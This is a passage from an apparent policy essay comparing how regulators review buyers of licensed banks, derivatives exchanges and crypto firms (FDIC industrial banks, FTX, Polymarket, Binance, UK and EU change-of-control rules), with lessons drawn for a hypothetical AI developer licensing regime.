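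Ford's bank will mainly buy car loans and leases from Ford dealers and raise money through online savings accounts. The FDIC's *Order* of January 22, 2026 requires the bank to start with at least $1.5 billion in capital and to keep capital of at least 15 percent of its assets. A majority of its directors must be independent of Ford. These are demanding terms. Nissan withdrew its own application in August 2026 after a difficult financial year and a review of the project's "scope, timing and requirements" (Sanneh, 2026, *Nissan pulls ILC application*).

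The rule is still unsettled. The FDIC proposed amendments in August 2024, withdrew them in July 2025, and asked the public for views instead. Acting FDIC chairman Travis Hill (2025) wrote in *Request for Information on Industrial Banks and Industrial Loan Companies* that the subject "continues to generate strong views".

A second exemption from 1987 has come back into use. In September 2026 the OCC conditionally approved a credit card bank for the card issuer Mission Lane, the first of its type in two decades, according to *OCC approves first CEBA credit card bank in 20 years* (Lucy, 2026).

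New charters may also become faster to get. In August, *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the FDIC would give qualified applicants for new banks a contingent approval within 120 days, followed by a year to organize. If industrial banks get the same treatment, an honest company will have less reason to buy an existing bank just to save time, but a company that expects to be refused a charter will have as much reason to buy as before.

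### Are these banks dangerous?

Supporters point mainly to the banks' record. From 2009 through 2011, the typical industrial bank had year-end capital of 13 to 15 percent of its assets, against a little over 9 percent at other insured institutions. Examiners gave the two groups similar ratings. Two small industrial banks failed during the crisis, a rate the FDIC considers about the same as that of community banks. None failed between the crisis and 2021, when the FDIC issued the rule. Supporters also argue that the charter adds competition, and that a large, diversified parent can rescue its bank more easily than a holding company that owns little besides its bank. One supporter, Frank Pignanelli, argues in *Not every company that wants a bank charter ought to get one* (2026) that only companies that meet rigorous requirements should get the charter.

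Critics say that nobody supervises the whole group, so trouble in the parent or another subsidiary can reach the bank before a regulator sees it. Several large owners came under stress in 2008 and 2009. Some went bankrupt, and others turned their industrial banks into ordinary commercial banks, partly to get government support. The FDIC replies that most of the converted banks were sound and that ordinary banking companies needed the same help. This is fair, but the conversions also put those groups under Federal Reserve supervision during the worst of the crisis, so the record is a weaker test of the exemption than it looks. Industrial banks' high capital is also partly due to the FDIC, which had required many of them to hold extra because their businesses were riskier.

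The other objection is to mixing banking and commerce. A bank owned by a carmaker might refuse credit to its parent's rivals or favor its parent's customers. Federal law limits a bank's dealings with its affiliates and requires those dealings to be on market terms, but it does not cover a refusal to lend to the parent's competitors. A low failure rate does not resolve this objection either. The FDIC holds that Congress allowed commercial ownership and only Congress can end it.

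Some of the most vocal critics of industrial banks compete with them. The community bankers' association ICBA (2026) opposed the Ford and General Motors approvals, and the Bank Policy Institute, another banking group, asked the FDIC to pause new applications. Their competing interest helps explain why the dispute has lasted so long, but it doesn't make them wrong about supervision.

### The same gap in an AI licensing law

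Suppose Alder and Birch's country now reviews anyone who wants to take control of a licensed AI developer, but exempts developers from licensing if they sell their models for a single field, such as chemistry. Birch cannot get approval to buy Alder, so it buys Cedar, an exempt developer with a large computing cluster. Cedar has no license, so the regulator does not review the purchase. Birch then has Cedar train a model that it sells only to chemists, though the model can also write software and find security flaws.

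If the exemption depends on the purpose for which Cedar sells the model, Birch is in much the same position as a bank with NOW accounts. A regulator that objects to what the model can actually do may lose in court, as the Federal Reserve did. A stricter review of Alder's buyers would not help, and would make Cedar more attractive. (Size thresholds, which current AI laws use, can leave a similar opening.)

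An exemption based on the model's tested abilities would be harder to exploit than one based on its stated purpose. But a very broad law can also lead to loopholes. The 1956 definition of a bank covered lenders that nobody wanted to regulate, and Congress's attempts to exclude them created the gap that Gulf and Western used. If a legislature wants an exemption, it can borrow from Part 354 and end the exemption when control changes. Cedar's founders could then keep working without a license, but Birch would need one to continue the work after buying them out.

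## FTX and Polymarket: buying licensed exchanges

Buying a licensed company was simpler under American derivatives law than under banking law. A licensed exchange had to tell its regulator when somebody bought it, but the regulator could not refuse the buyer. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought a licensed exchange this way in 2021. FTX, which its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran from the Bahamas, went bankrupt on November 11, 2022, after its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, had used FTX customers' money for its own trades. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In the year before the collapse, FTX and Alameda also bought into licensed companies in Australia, Cyprus and Washington State, so four sets of rules applied to much the same dishonest owner at about the same time.

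### Three licenses in one purchase

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American markets in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or Bitcoin. LedgerX, a crypto derivatives company, obtained three CFTC licenses between July 2017 and June 2019. They allowed it to run a futures exchange, a trading platform for swaps, and a clearinghouse, which stands between buyers and sellers and makes sure that both get paid. FTX's American arm acquired all three licenses by buying LedgerX's parent company. *S&C Advises FTX in Acquisition of Regulated Crypto Exchange LedgerX* (2021), from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, announced that the deal was complete and said that FTX expected it to help the company develop "a strong working relationship with the U.S. regulatory community".

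Like Birch's purchase of Alder, this was a share purchase, in which LedgerX kept its licenses and got a new owner. *Strategic Considerations for Transactions Involving CFTC-Registered Entities* (Kulkin, O'Flynn and Nathanson) describes what such a company had to report as of September 2025. A futures exchange had to notify the CFTC when it agreed to transfer 10 percent or more of its equity, no later than ten business days after the agreement became firm. A swap platform had the same deadline, but only for transfers of 50 percent or more. A clearinghouse had to report an ownership change three months ahead if it could have known by then, and again within two business days afterward.

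Three months is long enough for the CFTC to examine a buyer, but the notice doesn't give it the power to block the purchase, as a notice under the Change in Bank Control Act does for a bank regulator. The CFTC can ask an exchange to show that it still complies with the rules, and it reviews changes to the exchange's rulebook. These powers apply to the exchange and don't let the CFTC reject an owner it considers dishonest.

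### Australia: notice after the fact

In December 2021 FTX bought IFS Markets, an Australian firm with a license for derivatives and foreign exchange contracts. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) assesses whether the people behind a new applicant are fit and proper. But if someone buys the shares of a company that already has a license, the company only has to notify ASIC within 30 business days after the change. Parliament of Australia's *Transfers and sales of ASIC licences* quotes ASIC as saying that after such a purchase "there's definitely no look at the people who are now the controllers".

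Since 2020, ASIC has been able to suspend or cancel a license if it finds the new owner unfit, so in principle it could have removed FTX after the purchase. ASIC had concerns about FTX Australia at least six months before the collapse, according to Finance Magnates' *ASIC Had FTX Australia Under Surveillance Before Collapse*. But it suspended the license only on November 16, 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and cancelled it the following July.

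ASIC had made this type of license hard to get and had issued very few for some time. Officials told the parliamentary committee that the price of buying one had risen to $2 million within about five years and was probably well above that by then. The American moratoriums on industrial banks guarded against such a price rise by covering purchases as well as new charters.

It is not known how often rejected applicants do this. AAP's *FTX collapse shows need to tighten regulations* reported 797 changes of control at licensed Australian financial firms between 2019 and early 2023. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services asked ASIC how many buyers had previously failed to get the same license or had lost it. ASIC replied that a complete answer would take an unreasonable amount of staff time (*ASIC licence transfers*, 2023).

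License holders did not always comply even with the duty to notify. An ASIC survey from around 2017 found that 60 percent of license holders had gone through a material change of control, and that ASIC did not know about 85 percent of those cases. So about half of the license holders had changed control without the regulator's knowledge. Compliance may have improved since, because a 2019 review of firms that sold derivatives to the public found that they had reported every change over the previous three years.

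An official inquiry had recommended in 2014 that ASIC approve new owners, and the government had said it would give ASIC that power. ASIC warned that reviewing every change of ownership would need significant resources, but it estimated that 200 cases a year would take three or four more full-time staff. That seems a small increase for closing the gap. The committee recommended only that ASIC examine purchases of high-risk licenses and count the buyers it had once turned down.

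### Cyprus: a review that approved FTX

Cyprus's securities regulator, CySEC, could refuse a new owner, a power the CFTC and ASIC lacked. In March 2022 FTX bought K-DNA, an investment firm licensed in Cyprus, and European Union law required CySEC to assess FTX as the new owner. CySEC had to look at FTX's financial statements and could scrutinize its executives. It approved FTX after six months, a few weeks before FTX collapsed.

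*How did EU regulators miss the FTX horror story?* lists several warning signs. FTX's chief regulatory officer had been a lawyer for an online gambling company whose insiders cheated other players, and FTX's auditor advertised a headquarters in the "metaverse". Harry Eddis, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, defended the regulator, saying it was optimistic to expect licensing staff to find fraud in the accounts they receive. His defense is reasonable for the accounts, since FTX had taken steps to hide the fraud. But CySEC could have asked about the executives' histories and the choice of auditor without any forensic work.

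CySEC suspended the license on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. It did so partly because it doubted the suitability of the firm's managers, according to the Malta Financial Services Authority's *Suspension of Authorisation of FTX EU Ltd* (2022). The crypto exchange Backpack later bought the Cypriot company, again with CySEC's approval.

### Alameda's stake in Farmington State Bank

The fourth purchase came under American bank-control law, which is much stricter than the CFTC's rules. Farmington State Bank, in rural Washington, was the 26th-smallest bank in the country when FBH took it over in 2020. FBH's main shareholder was Jean Chalopin, chair of the Bahamian bank Deltec. The Federal Reserve and the state regulator approved the takeover on conditions, which BankRegBlog describes in *Federal Reserve and Washington DFI Execute Enforcement Action with Moonstone Bank*. One condition required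 FBH to give the Federal Reserve 30 days' notice before changing its business plan. When the bank joined the Federal Reserve System in 2021, it also promised not to adopt a strategy based on digital assets without approval.

The bank renamed itself Moonstone, and in January 2022 Alameda invested $11.5 million in FBH. The Federal Reserve could have blocked the investment if it gave Alameda control. Moonstone said it did not, because Alameda held under 10 percent of the common shares, had no board seat and took no part in management.

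Schwartz (2023), in *The enduring mystery of Moonstone Bank*, doubted this. The bank's filings showed the value of its common stock rising from $1.35 million to $13.4 million with the investment, and he calculated that Alameda must own well over 80 percent. His figures don't quite prove it, because they may record the money shareholders put in rather than the number of shares each one got, and a late investor who pays a high price gets fewer shares for the same money. The bank explained that Alameda had bought in at a valuation of $115 million, which would make its stake about 10 percent. But that is an extraordinary price for one of the smallest banks in the country, and it gives a regulator good reason to ask what else Alameda expected to get.

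It is unclear whether anyone at the Federal Reserve asked. The Fed declined to comment to Schwartz, and a former official told him that a bank so small had to file paperwork only twice a year. BankRegBlog leaves open whether the parties were right to think they needed no approval.

In August 2023, the Federal Reserve took action against Farmington, citing a change of business plan without permission (Federal Reserve, 2023). The bank had agreed to help another company issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, in return for half of certain fees. By the time the Federal Reserve acted, Farmington was already selling its loans and deposits to another bank. The conditions from 2020 and 2021 did not keep Alameda out, but they gave regulators a violation they could prove without settling who controlled the bank.

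### Why LedgerX's customers kept their money

More than 130 FTX companies filed for bankruptcy, and LedgerX was one of the few that did not. The CFTC's chairman said in *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture* (2022) that LedgerX's customer property was secure. FTX had reported that LedgerX held more cash than all the bankrupt companies combined.

The CFTC had required LedgerX to keep customers' property separate from its own and to hold enough capital to cover up to a year of operating costs. An independent accountant had to audit its digital assets every year. According to Basar's *CFTC Has Feet on the Ground at LedgerX* (2022), LedgerX also went through monthly, quarterly and annual examinations and could not pledge or reinvest its reserve. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Why Congress Needs to Act* (2024) records that Behnam told senators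 that separating customer property had stopped other FTX companies from taking LedgerX customers' money.

This is good evidence that customers can be safe under an owner their regulator has not vetted. CySEC reviewed and approved FTX. The CFTC had no power to vet FTX, but its rules on customer money still protected LedgerX's customers. The FTX case suggests that a regulator limited to one of these protections should choose rules on customer money over vetting owners.

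But those rules depend on managers who follow them, and an owner can replace the managers. Behnam said the CFTC could keep LedgerX solvent "absent fraud", according to Tiber Creek Group's *Senate Ag FTX Collapse Hearing* (2022). FTX had owned LedgerX for only about a year, and John Ray, who ran FTX through its bankruptcy, credited LedgerX with "responsible management". The CFTC also regulated the broker MF Global, which took $1.6 billion of its customers' money as it ran out of cash in 2011, even though the law forbade it to use that money for its own purposes.

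FTX had also asked the CFTC to change LedgerX's license so that LedgerX could settle a wider range of crypto derivatives directly with customers, without brokers in between. Behnam testified that this request had dominated his agency's meetings with Bankman-Fried, according to NBC New York. The CFTC had been considering the request for about a year when FTX collapsed, and LedgerX then withdrew it. The CFTC therefore had some power over the new owner, because FTX needed its permission to do anything much more ambitious with the license it had bought.

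Walling LedgerX off from the rest of FTX also meant that the CFTC had no authority to examine the other FTX companies, and Behnam said it had no insight into how they treated their customers' money. A review of FTX as a buyer would have given the CFTC a chance to ask about this.

For an AI developer, a wall of this type would be harder to maintain. Suppose the regulator let Birch buy Alder on condition that Birch never had access to Alder's weights, never put its own people on the training team, and never chose the next model. Those terms would answer the objections to Birch but deny it most of what it was paying for, so Birch would have a strong motive to get around the wall from the first day. FTX had less motive, because it could earn fees from LedgerX without touching customers' deposits. A breach would also be harder to detect, because copying the weights leaves the original in place,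 whereas an auditor can check whether customers' money is still in the bank.

### Johnson's proposal

After the collapse, FTX's bankruptcy managers put LedgerX up for auction, and the CFTC again had no vote on the buyer. In her *Keynote Address of Commissioner Kristin Johnson at Digital Assets @ Duke Conference* (2023), Johnson asked Congress to let the CFTC investigate any firm seeking 10 percent or more of a licensed exchange or clearinghouse, unless the CFTC already supervised that firm. The power would cover sales in bankruptcy. In the meantime, she urged her fellow commissioners to start work on a rule that would give them more information about a buyer's finances, governance and risk management.

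The speech called for authority to conduct "due diligence", which need not include the power to refuse a purchase. But in an interview around the same time, Johnson complained that the CFTC had "no approval authority" over the sale, and American Banker's *Regulator says FTX's LedgerX auction shows need for more CFTC clout* reports that she wanted the power to approve or reject such purchases. That power matters because a regulator that can investigate but not refuse still relies on the buyer's goodwill.

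Until then, the CFTC had relied on buyers to answer its questions voluntarily, which they generally did. Johnson thought this had worked well enough in several recent deals. In 2022, the crypto companies Coinbase and Crypto.com and the exchange operator Cboe had all bought CFTC-licensed businesses. But she doubted that "moral suasion" would be enough in "the hard cases". She also noted that many of LedgerX's protections came from the terms of its own registration and from CFTC practice, not from general rules, so customers of another exchange with a bad owner might have less protection.

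Her proposal might not have stopped FTX in 2021, because the CFTC might have received the same misleading accounts that CySEC did and approved the purchase. The CFTC would have had a somewhat better chance of stopping FTX if it had used the review to ask about Alameda and the offshore exchange, and had treated a poor answer as grounds for refusal. Miami International Holdings, an exchange operator, eventually bought LedgerX out of the bankruptcy.

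### Polymarket buys a twelve-day-old license

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. In 2022 the CFTC fined the largest of these markets, Polymarket, $1.4 million for offering the contracts without registering, and Polymarket left the United States. On July 9, 2025, the CFTC licensed a new exchange called QCX. Twelve days later Polymarket (2025) announced that it had bought the company that owns QCX and its clearinghouse for $112 million, and that this would allow it to return to the United States.

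The CFTC had therefore just finished examining QCX when control passed to a company it had penalized three years earlier. It may well have known what was coming, since a clearinghouse normally has to report a change of owner three months ahead. Even so, it had no formal decision to make about Polymarket. (In Australia, ASIC once cancelled a license after finding that the applicant had agreed to sell the company before the license was granted.)

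Polymarket's position differs somewhat from Birch's. The CFTC had punished it for operating without a license, and buying a licensed exchange is one way to stop doing that. Its American customers now trade under rules that did not apply to its offshore market. The argument against the purchase is that a past violation is evidence of how a company will behave, which a regulator should weigh before the company gets a license. The CFTC might have decided, perhaps correctly, that Polymarket had reformed.

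The CFTC did make a decision about the license soon afterward. QCX's original terms barred brokers from handling customers' trades on the exchange. In August the exchange, by then doing business as Polymarket US, asked the CFTC to remove this restriction, and the CFTC agreed on November 24. The CFTC's *Amended Order of Designation* (2025) bases the decision on the exchange's market surveillance, reporting and clearing, and does not address the new owner's record. The CFTC could routinely examine an exchange's current owner whenever the exchange asks to change its license, though this would miss owners who are satisfied with the license they bought.

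In July 2026 the sports merchandise and betting company Fanatics also bought a licensed exchange and clearinghouse from BGC Group (Dawson, 2026, *Fanatics acquires its own prediction market exchange from BGC Group*). Companies could still apply for a license instead. A month earlier, the CFTC had licensed an exchange set up by the prediction market Novig (Mamudi, 2026, *Novig cleared to launch prediction markets with CFTC approval*).

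### Changes since 2023

Neither Congress nor the CFTC appears to have created the approval power that Johnson wanted. The notice rules that Kulkin and colleagues described were still in force in September 2025. That month, the CFTC withdrew a proposed rule on governance and conflicts of interest at exchanges, according to PRIA's *CFTC Pulls Plug on Market Conflict Rules for Now* (2025).

The CFTC returned to conflicts of interest on July 30, 2026, with a proposal on exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers and trading firms that share an owner. Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity* says it would allow most of these arrangements if the companies met certain safeguards. K&L Gates' *Vertical Integration Under Scrutiny* (2026) says an exchange's sister trading firm could not trade on that exchange, with a conditional exception for market makers, which stand ready to buy and sell at quoted prices. This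 restriction targets the kind of conflict that existed between FTX and Alameda. Like the rules that protected LedgerX's customers, the proposal would limit what an owner's companies may do, without any test of the owner's honesty.

Congress has also considered broader crypto legislation. On September 15, 2026, the Senate failed to advance the main bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026).

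## Approval of owners and managers in the UK and the EU

British regulators already have the power that Johnson wanted for the CFTC. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who decides to take control of a licensed financial firm must notify the regulator and wait for its decision. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, decides cases involving banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decides most of the others. The British rules follow an EU directive from 2007, and the EU's rules for banks are still very similar. Both systems also assess the people who will run the firm.

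### Who has to notify

Under Part XII of the act, *Control Over Authorised Persons*, a buyer becomes a controller on reaching 10 percent of the shares or votes in a firm or its parent company. It must notify the regulator again before it reaches 20, 30 or 50 percent. As in American bank law, people who act in concert must add their holdings together, and the FCA interprets this rule broadly in its *Prudential Assessment of Acquisitions and Increases in Control* (2024). If a shareholder with 2 percent agrees with a shareholder who has 9 percent not to vote, each becomes a controller with 11 percent. Inaction can also count as a decision to acquire control, according to the FCA's *Change in control*, for example when a shareholder lets its stake drift over a threshold.

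A smaller holding also counts if it gives the buyer significant influence over management. The FCA's guidance lists signs of this influence, such as a veto over the business plan, a power to appoint directors, and ownership of intellectual property or outsourced services that the firm relies on. Suppose Birch owned 3 percent of Alder and also supplied the computing cluster that Alder used to train its models. A regulator with these rules could argue that Birch was a controller. But the act covers only influence that results from shares or votes, so if Birch held no shares, the same supply contract would not make it a controller.

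### Grounds for refusal

The regulator may object only if the buyer's information is incomplete or if the regulator has reasonable grounds based on criteria listed in the act. The criteria cover the buyer's reputation and finances, and the reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of the people who will direct the firm. They also cover the firm's ability to keep meeting the requirements that apply to it, any suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing, and whether the structure of the buyer's group would allow effective supervision. The regulator must ignore the "economic needs of the market", so it cannot refuse a buyer on the grounds that the country already has enough banks.

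Parts of the FCA's guidance closely fit the evasion problem. The FCA considers whether the buyer has ever had a license refused or revoked, and whether it has been open with regulators. If the purchase would transform the firm's business, the FCA may ask why the buyer is buying a firm instead of using "another regulatory application route". It also treats a price far above the firm's market value as a possible sign of money laundering, taking into account whether the firm is dormant. Birch would do badly under this guidance because its application was refused and its directors lied, although the FCA weighs each case individually and no single factor automatically rules out a buyer.

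In 2018 the regulator could attach conditions to an approval only if it would otherwise have refused, or if the other regulator directed it to. It can now impose them whenever they would advance its objectives. The FCA gives the example of a buyer with unresolved legal proceedings, and the PRA (2024) has issued a similar statement for the firms it supervises. Breaking a condition is a criminal offense. Conditions are a better tool than the assurances the Federal Reserve accepted about BCCI, because the regulator has to write down what it expects and can change the terms later.

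### Sixty working days

The regulator has 60 working days to decide, counted from the day it acknowledges a complete notice. It can pause this period once to ask for information, for up to 20 working days, or 30 if the buyer is foreign or not already supervised. It may ask more questions after that, but it can't pause the period again. If the period ends without a decision, the purchase counts as approved.

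Suppose Birch is a foreign company, and on day 50 the regulator asks for an audit of its security. Birch takes 45 working days to send it. The clock resumes after 30 working days and runs out ten working days later, five working days before the audit arrives. The regulator can avoid approving the purchase by default if it objects in time, or tells Birch in time that its notice is incomplete. Approval by silence protects buyers from a regulator that fails to act, but it is a poor default for a purchase that may be impossible to undo.

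*FCA updates on change in control delays* (Radmore, 2022) reported that the FCA took about six weeks to assign a case officer, and that many notices arrived incomplete. The FCA has since improved. Its *Regulating existing businesses 2025/26* reports that it met the deadline in 99.9 percent of cases, missing it once. Its *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* shows that it closed 1,221 cases over the year, and that the median time from receipt to decision was 41 calendar days in the final quarter.

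A buyer who closes the deal without notifying the regulator, closes before it has decided, or gives it materially false information commits an offense punishable by a fine. A buyer who closes despite the regulator's objection can go to prison for up to two years. The regulator can also restrict what the buyer does with the shares and ask a court to order their sale, according to the FCA's *SUP 11.7 Acquisition or increase of control*. A forced sale works reasonably well for a financial adviser or a small bank, but it would not recover model weights the buyer had copied.

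### Approval of managers

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a firm must get the regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior post, such as chief executive or head of compliance. The regime began with banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019. The regulator assesses whether the candidate is fit and proper, based on their honesty, reputation, competence and personal finances. The firm itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could still do serious harm, such as financial advisers, are fit and proper. In 2023/24 the FCA's register showed about 62,000 people approved for senior posts and nearly 170,000 in certified posts, according to FIN's *FCA reports on secondary objective progress* (2024). That year the FCA approved more than 6,000 applications for senior posts, and about 500 failed or were withdrawn.

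The FCA connects this test to the review of buyers. It expects the firm to apply for approval of any new directors, or at least provide draft applications, at about the same time as the buyer sends its notice. If the FCA considers a proposed director unfit, it may oppose the purchase. The timing matters because once the deal has closed, the regulator has to argue about managers with an owner who is already in charge.

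Each senior manager also has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The law applies to anyone who was a senior manager at the time of the violation, so managers remain responsible after they resign or the firm is sold. One example comes from TSB, a British bank that the Spanish bank Sabadell bought in 2015. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a computer system run by another Sabadell company. The move failed badly and locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not supervising the outsourcing properly.

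If Alder were a British bank, the executive who concealed its safety incident would still be accountable after Birch took over. Birch's directors would not be accountable for the old incident unless they let the violation continue, but they would need approval before running Alder. The regime offers much less protection in a license-and-hire deal, because Alder's managers would move to an unlicensed company, which does not need approval for its managers.

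EU law also requires bank directors to have a good reputation, enough knowledge and experience, enough time for the job, and independence of mind. The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses the boards of the largest banks in the euro area, and national authorities assess the others. New EU rules require banks to draw up a statement of each senior manager's duties, as British firms do. However, the EU has no general equivalent of the British rule that makes senior managers answer for violations in their areas.

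Evidence that the British regime changes behavior is fairly weak. Most firms surveyed for the PRA's 2020 evaluation said the regime had improved conduct, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work. Complaints have mostly been about cost and delay. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification rules from statute and letting regulators reduce the number of senior posts that need advance approval. The FCA and the Treasury have also agreed on shorter statutory deadlines, according to the FCA's *Theme 1*, and the FCA has voluntarily reported against them since late 2025. The target for deciding most senior manager applications fell from three months to two. Radmore notes in *FCA updates authorisations metrics* that the FCA missed some of the new targets in the first quarter because it thought certain cases, including some involving senior managers,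 needed more time.

A lighter test for managers makes sense when the regulator knows a firm's owner well, but it would be riskier right after a purchase, when the new owner is likely to replace several managers at once. The Treasury could therefore keep advance approval for any senior appointment in the first few years after a change of control, as the FDIC does for three years at new or newly acquired industrial banks.

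### One objection in ten months

The FCA almost never formally refuses a buyer. In response to a freedom of information request, it said that it had received 1,153 cases seeking approval between August 2024 and May 2025. It had approved 1,051, buyers had withdrawn 75, and 26 were still open. In the remaining case, it had issued a warning that it proposed to object, because of concerns about the buyer's reputation and finances and the people who would run the firm. Refusals were also rare from 2013 to 2015, when the FCA received 4,528 notices, including some from owners reducing their stakes, and rejected four (FCA, 2016). Owners and buyers withdrew 161.

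The FCA often writes to a buyer that it is minded to object, and the buyer usually withdraws to avoid the cost and a public decision. If all 75 withdrawals were prompted by the FCA's objections, it turned away nearly 7 percent of the buyers whose cases had ended. If they were all for unrelated reasons, such as a collapsed deal, the rate was about 0.1 percent. The FCA says that withdrawals are frequently a response to its concerns, so the rate is probably closer to 7 percent, but it does not publish the reason for each withdrawal.

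Some unsuitable buyers never file a notice because their lawyers tell them they would fail, so counts of notices omit them. One would therefore expect a very low refusal rate both from a strict regulator with clear standards and from one that approves nearly everybody. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need to know how often approved buyers later cause harm and how many buyers who withdrew went on to buy a license elsewhere.

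New applicants to the FCA seem to fail several times as often as buyers of licensed firms. FIN reported that about 1,200 applications from firms failed or were withdrawn in 2023/24, a year in which the FCA approved just over 1,000 new firms. Some of the 1,200 probably came from existing firms that wanted to change their licenses. Part of the gap arises because many changes of control are reorganizations within a group or purchases by companies the FCA already supervises. But a firm that expects to struggle with a new application could reasonably conclude that buying is easier.

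Many owners also skip the review. In the same ten months, the FCA received 296 notices about deals that had already closed without its approval, about a fifth of all the cases it heard about. The FCA (2019) explained that it cannot approve or reject such deals and can only decide whether to use its supervisory powers or prosecute. In 1,295 of the 1,363 such cases from 2014 to 2018, it told the buyers that it would take no action for the time being. Many of these were presumably honest mistakes at small firms. But if the FCA usually responds only with a letter, the threat of prosecution will do little to deter a determined buyer.

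One of the few formal objections shows what the FCA can catch. A financial adviser took a third of a small advisory firm the day after it got its license in February 2014, then had to reverse the purchase and apply properly to buy the stake, for £33. Two previous employers said they had dismissed her, and one alleged that she had signed identity certificates for clients she had never met. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2016), she left out one dismissal and described the other as a matter of paperwork. The FCA objected because of this lack of candor and did not have to prove the original allegations. It knew about the omitted dismissal because it had dealt with her before, an advantage it would not have with a buyer from abroad.

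The FCA also cannot easily count foreign buyers. When asked how many change in control notices over a year involved an ultimate owner based outside the UK and the EU, it replied that finding out would exceed the cost limit for such requests (*Information on change in control applications*, 2026). A government worried about who might acquire frontier AI models would want that number readily available.

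### Binance buys EddieUK

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, bought a small British investment firm called EddieUK in 2020. The firm had been licensed since April 2018 to advise on and deal in investments, among other things, but not to run a crypto exchange. According to the FCA's *First Supervisory Notice* (2021), the FCA received notice of the purchase on April 27, 2020 and approved it on May 29. EddieUK kept its permissions and changed its name to Binance Markets.

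A separate law required crypto exchanges to register with the FCA under money laundering rules. Fortune (2021) reported that more than 90 percent of the crypto firms the FCA assessed had withdrawn their applications after it intervened. Binance Markets applied for this registration in June 2020, so Binance did not avoid the requirement through the purchase. The purchase did give Binance a connection to a regulated firm. Within weeks the FCA was concerned that Binance Markets was advertising itself as authorized to offer crypto trading, and the firm agreed to stop.

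In April and May 2021 the FCA sent the firm two formal demands for information, asking for the names and functions of all the companies in the Binance group and which of them ran binance.com. The firm did not provide this information, and called some of the questions inappropriate and irrelevant to its application. The firm had done no regulated business since the purchase, had no final business plan, and had no approved managers, although it had applied for three. On June 25, 2021 the FCA barred the firm from any regulated activity without written consent, concluding that it was "not capable of being effectively supervised".

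The FCA could have refused the purchase on nearly the same ground a year earlier, since the act lets it object if the structure of the buyer's group would prevent effective supervision. It is unclear whether the FCA asked about the structure in 2020. If Binance had refused to answer, the incomplete information would itself have been a reason to object. EddieUK was tiny and could not legally run a crypto exchange, so the FCA may have thought the purchase posed little risk. But the 2021 demands did not depend on anything the firm had done since the purchase, and they would have been just as useful before it.

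The ban had a limited effect on Binance's British customers, who could still use binance.com, a site run by companies outside the UK. The FCA had found no apparent barrier to British customers using the site to buy products that resembled the crypto derivatives it had banned for retail customers. But because Binance owned a British firm, the FCA could put some pressure on it. The FCA ordered the firm to post a notice on binance.com saying that the firm was not permitted to do regulated business in the UK. The FCA's *Consumer warning on Binance Markets Limited and the Binance Group* (2021) confirmed in August that the firm had complied and that the restrictions remained in place.

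### A loan to Digivault's parent

In March 2022 a Binance company called Bifinity agreed to lend $36 million to Eqonex, whose subsidiary Digivault had the registration Binance lacked. Digivault, which stores crypto for customers, was one of the few firms the FCA had registered by June 2021, according to The Block's *UK regulator bans Binance Markets Limited from regulated activities in the country*. Bifinity could exchange the loan for shares, and the loan also gave it certain contractual rights over Eqonex.

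The FCA said in *Recent statements by Binance and Eqonex Limited* that people and companies in the Binance group might have become beneficial owners of Digivault as a result of the deal. The FCA had no power to assess them beforehand, because Part XII did not cover firms registered only under the money laundering rules. It could only suspend or cancel Digivault's registration afterward, which would have harmed Digivault's existing customers as well as its new investor.

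The government closed much of this gap in August 2022, when an amendment to the money laundering regulations required buyers of registered crypto firms to get the FCA's approval first. The threshold is 25 percent, according to the law firm Harper James, compared with 10 percent for most other financial firms. A lender with a convertible loan could stay below 25 percent and still have considerable influence, so the amendment might not catch another deal like Bifinity's. Crypto firms are due to need full authorization from October 2027, which should bring their owners under the ordinary rules.

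The UK therefore repeated the mistake Congress made with industrial banks. It created a new type of permission without the owner review required for older types, and a company that had trouble with the regulator found the gap within about two years. A legislature creating an AI license could easily omit this review too, because no one needs to review later owners when the first license is granted.

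### Mergers and asset transfers in the EU

Under EU banking law, a stake of 10 percent or more, or one that gives significant influence, is a qualifying holding. The higher thresholds, the 60-working-day assessment period and the grounds for refusal closely resemble the British ones. In the euro area, the buyer notifies the national authority, which prepares a proposal for the ECB. The ECB makes the final decision, even for small banks it does not supervise day to day. National regulators decide on purchases of investment firms, which is why CySEC alone decided on FTX's purchase in Cyprus.

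Buyers can challenge a refusal in court. The General Court case *YH v European Central Bank* (2025) concerned a proposed buyer's reputation and professional competence, whether the stake was a qualifying holding, and the buyer's right to be heard. An AI regulator would face the same arguments, so it would need to record its reasons carefully even when confident that the buyer is unsuitable.

Rules on qualifying holdings do not cover asset sales and do not fit mergers well. The EU's sixth Capital Requirements Directive, which member states had to apply from January 11, 2026, addresses both. A bank that wants to merge or divide must generally get a positive opinion from its supervisor before completing the deal. A bank also needs clearance to buy a stake in another company if the stake is worth at least 15 percent of the bank's eligible capital.

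Merger review could matter more than the licensing of new banks. Among smaller banks in the euro area, the ECB counted 49 mergers and six new licenses in 2025.

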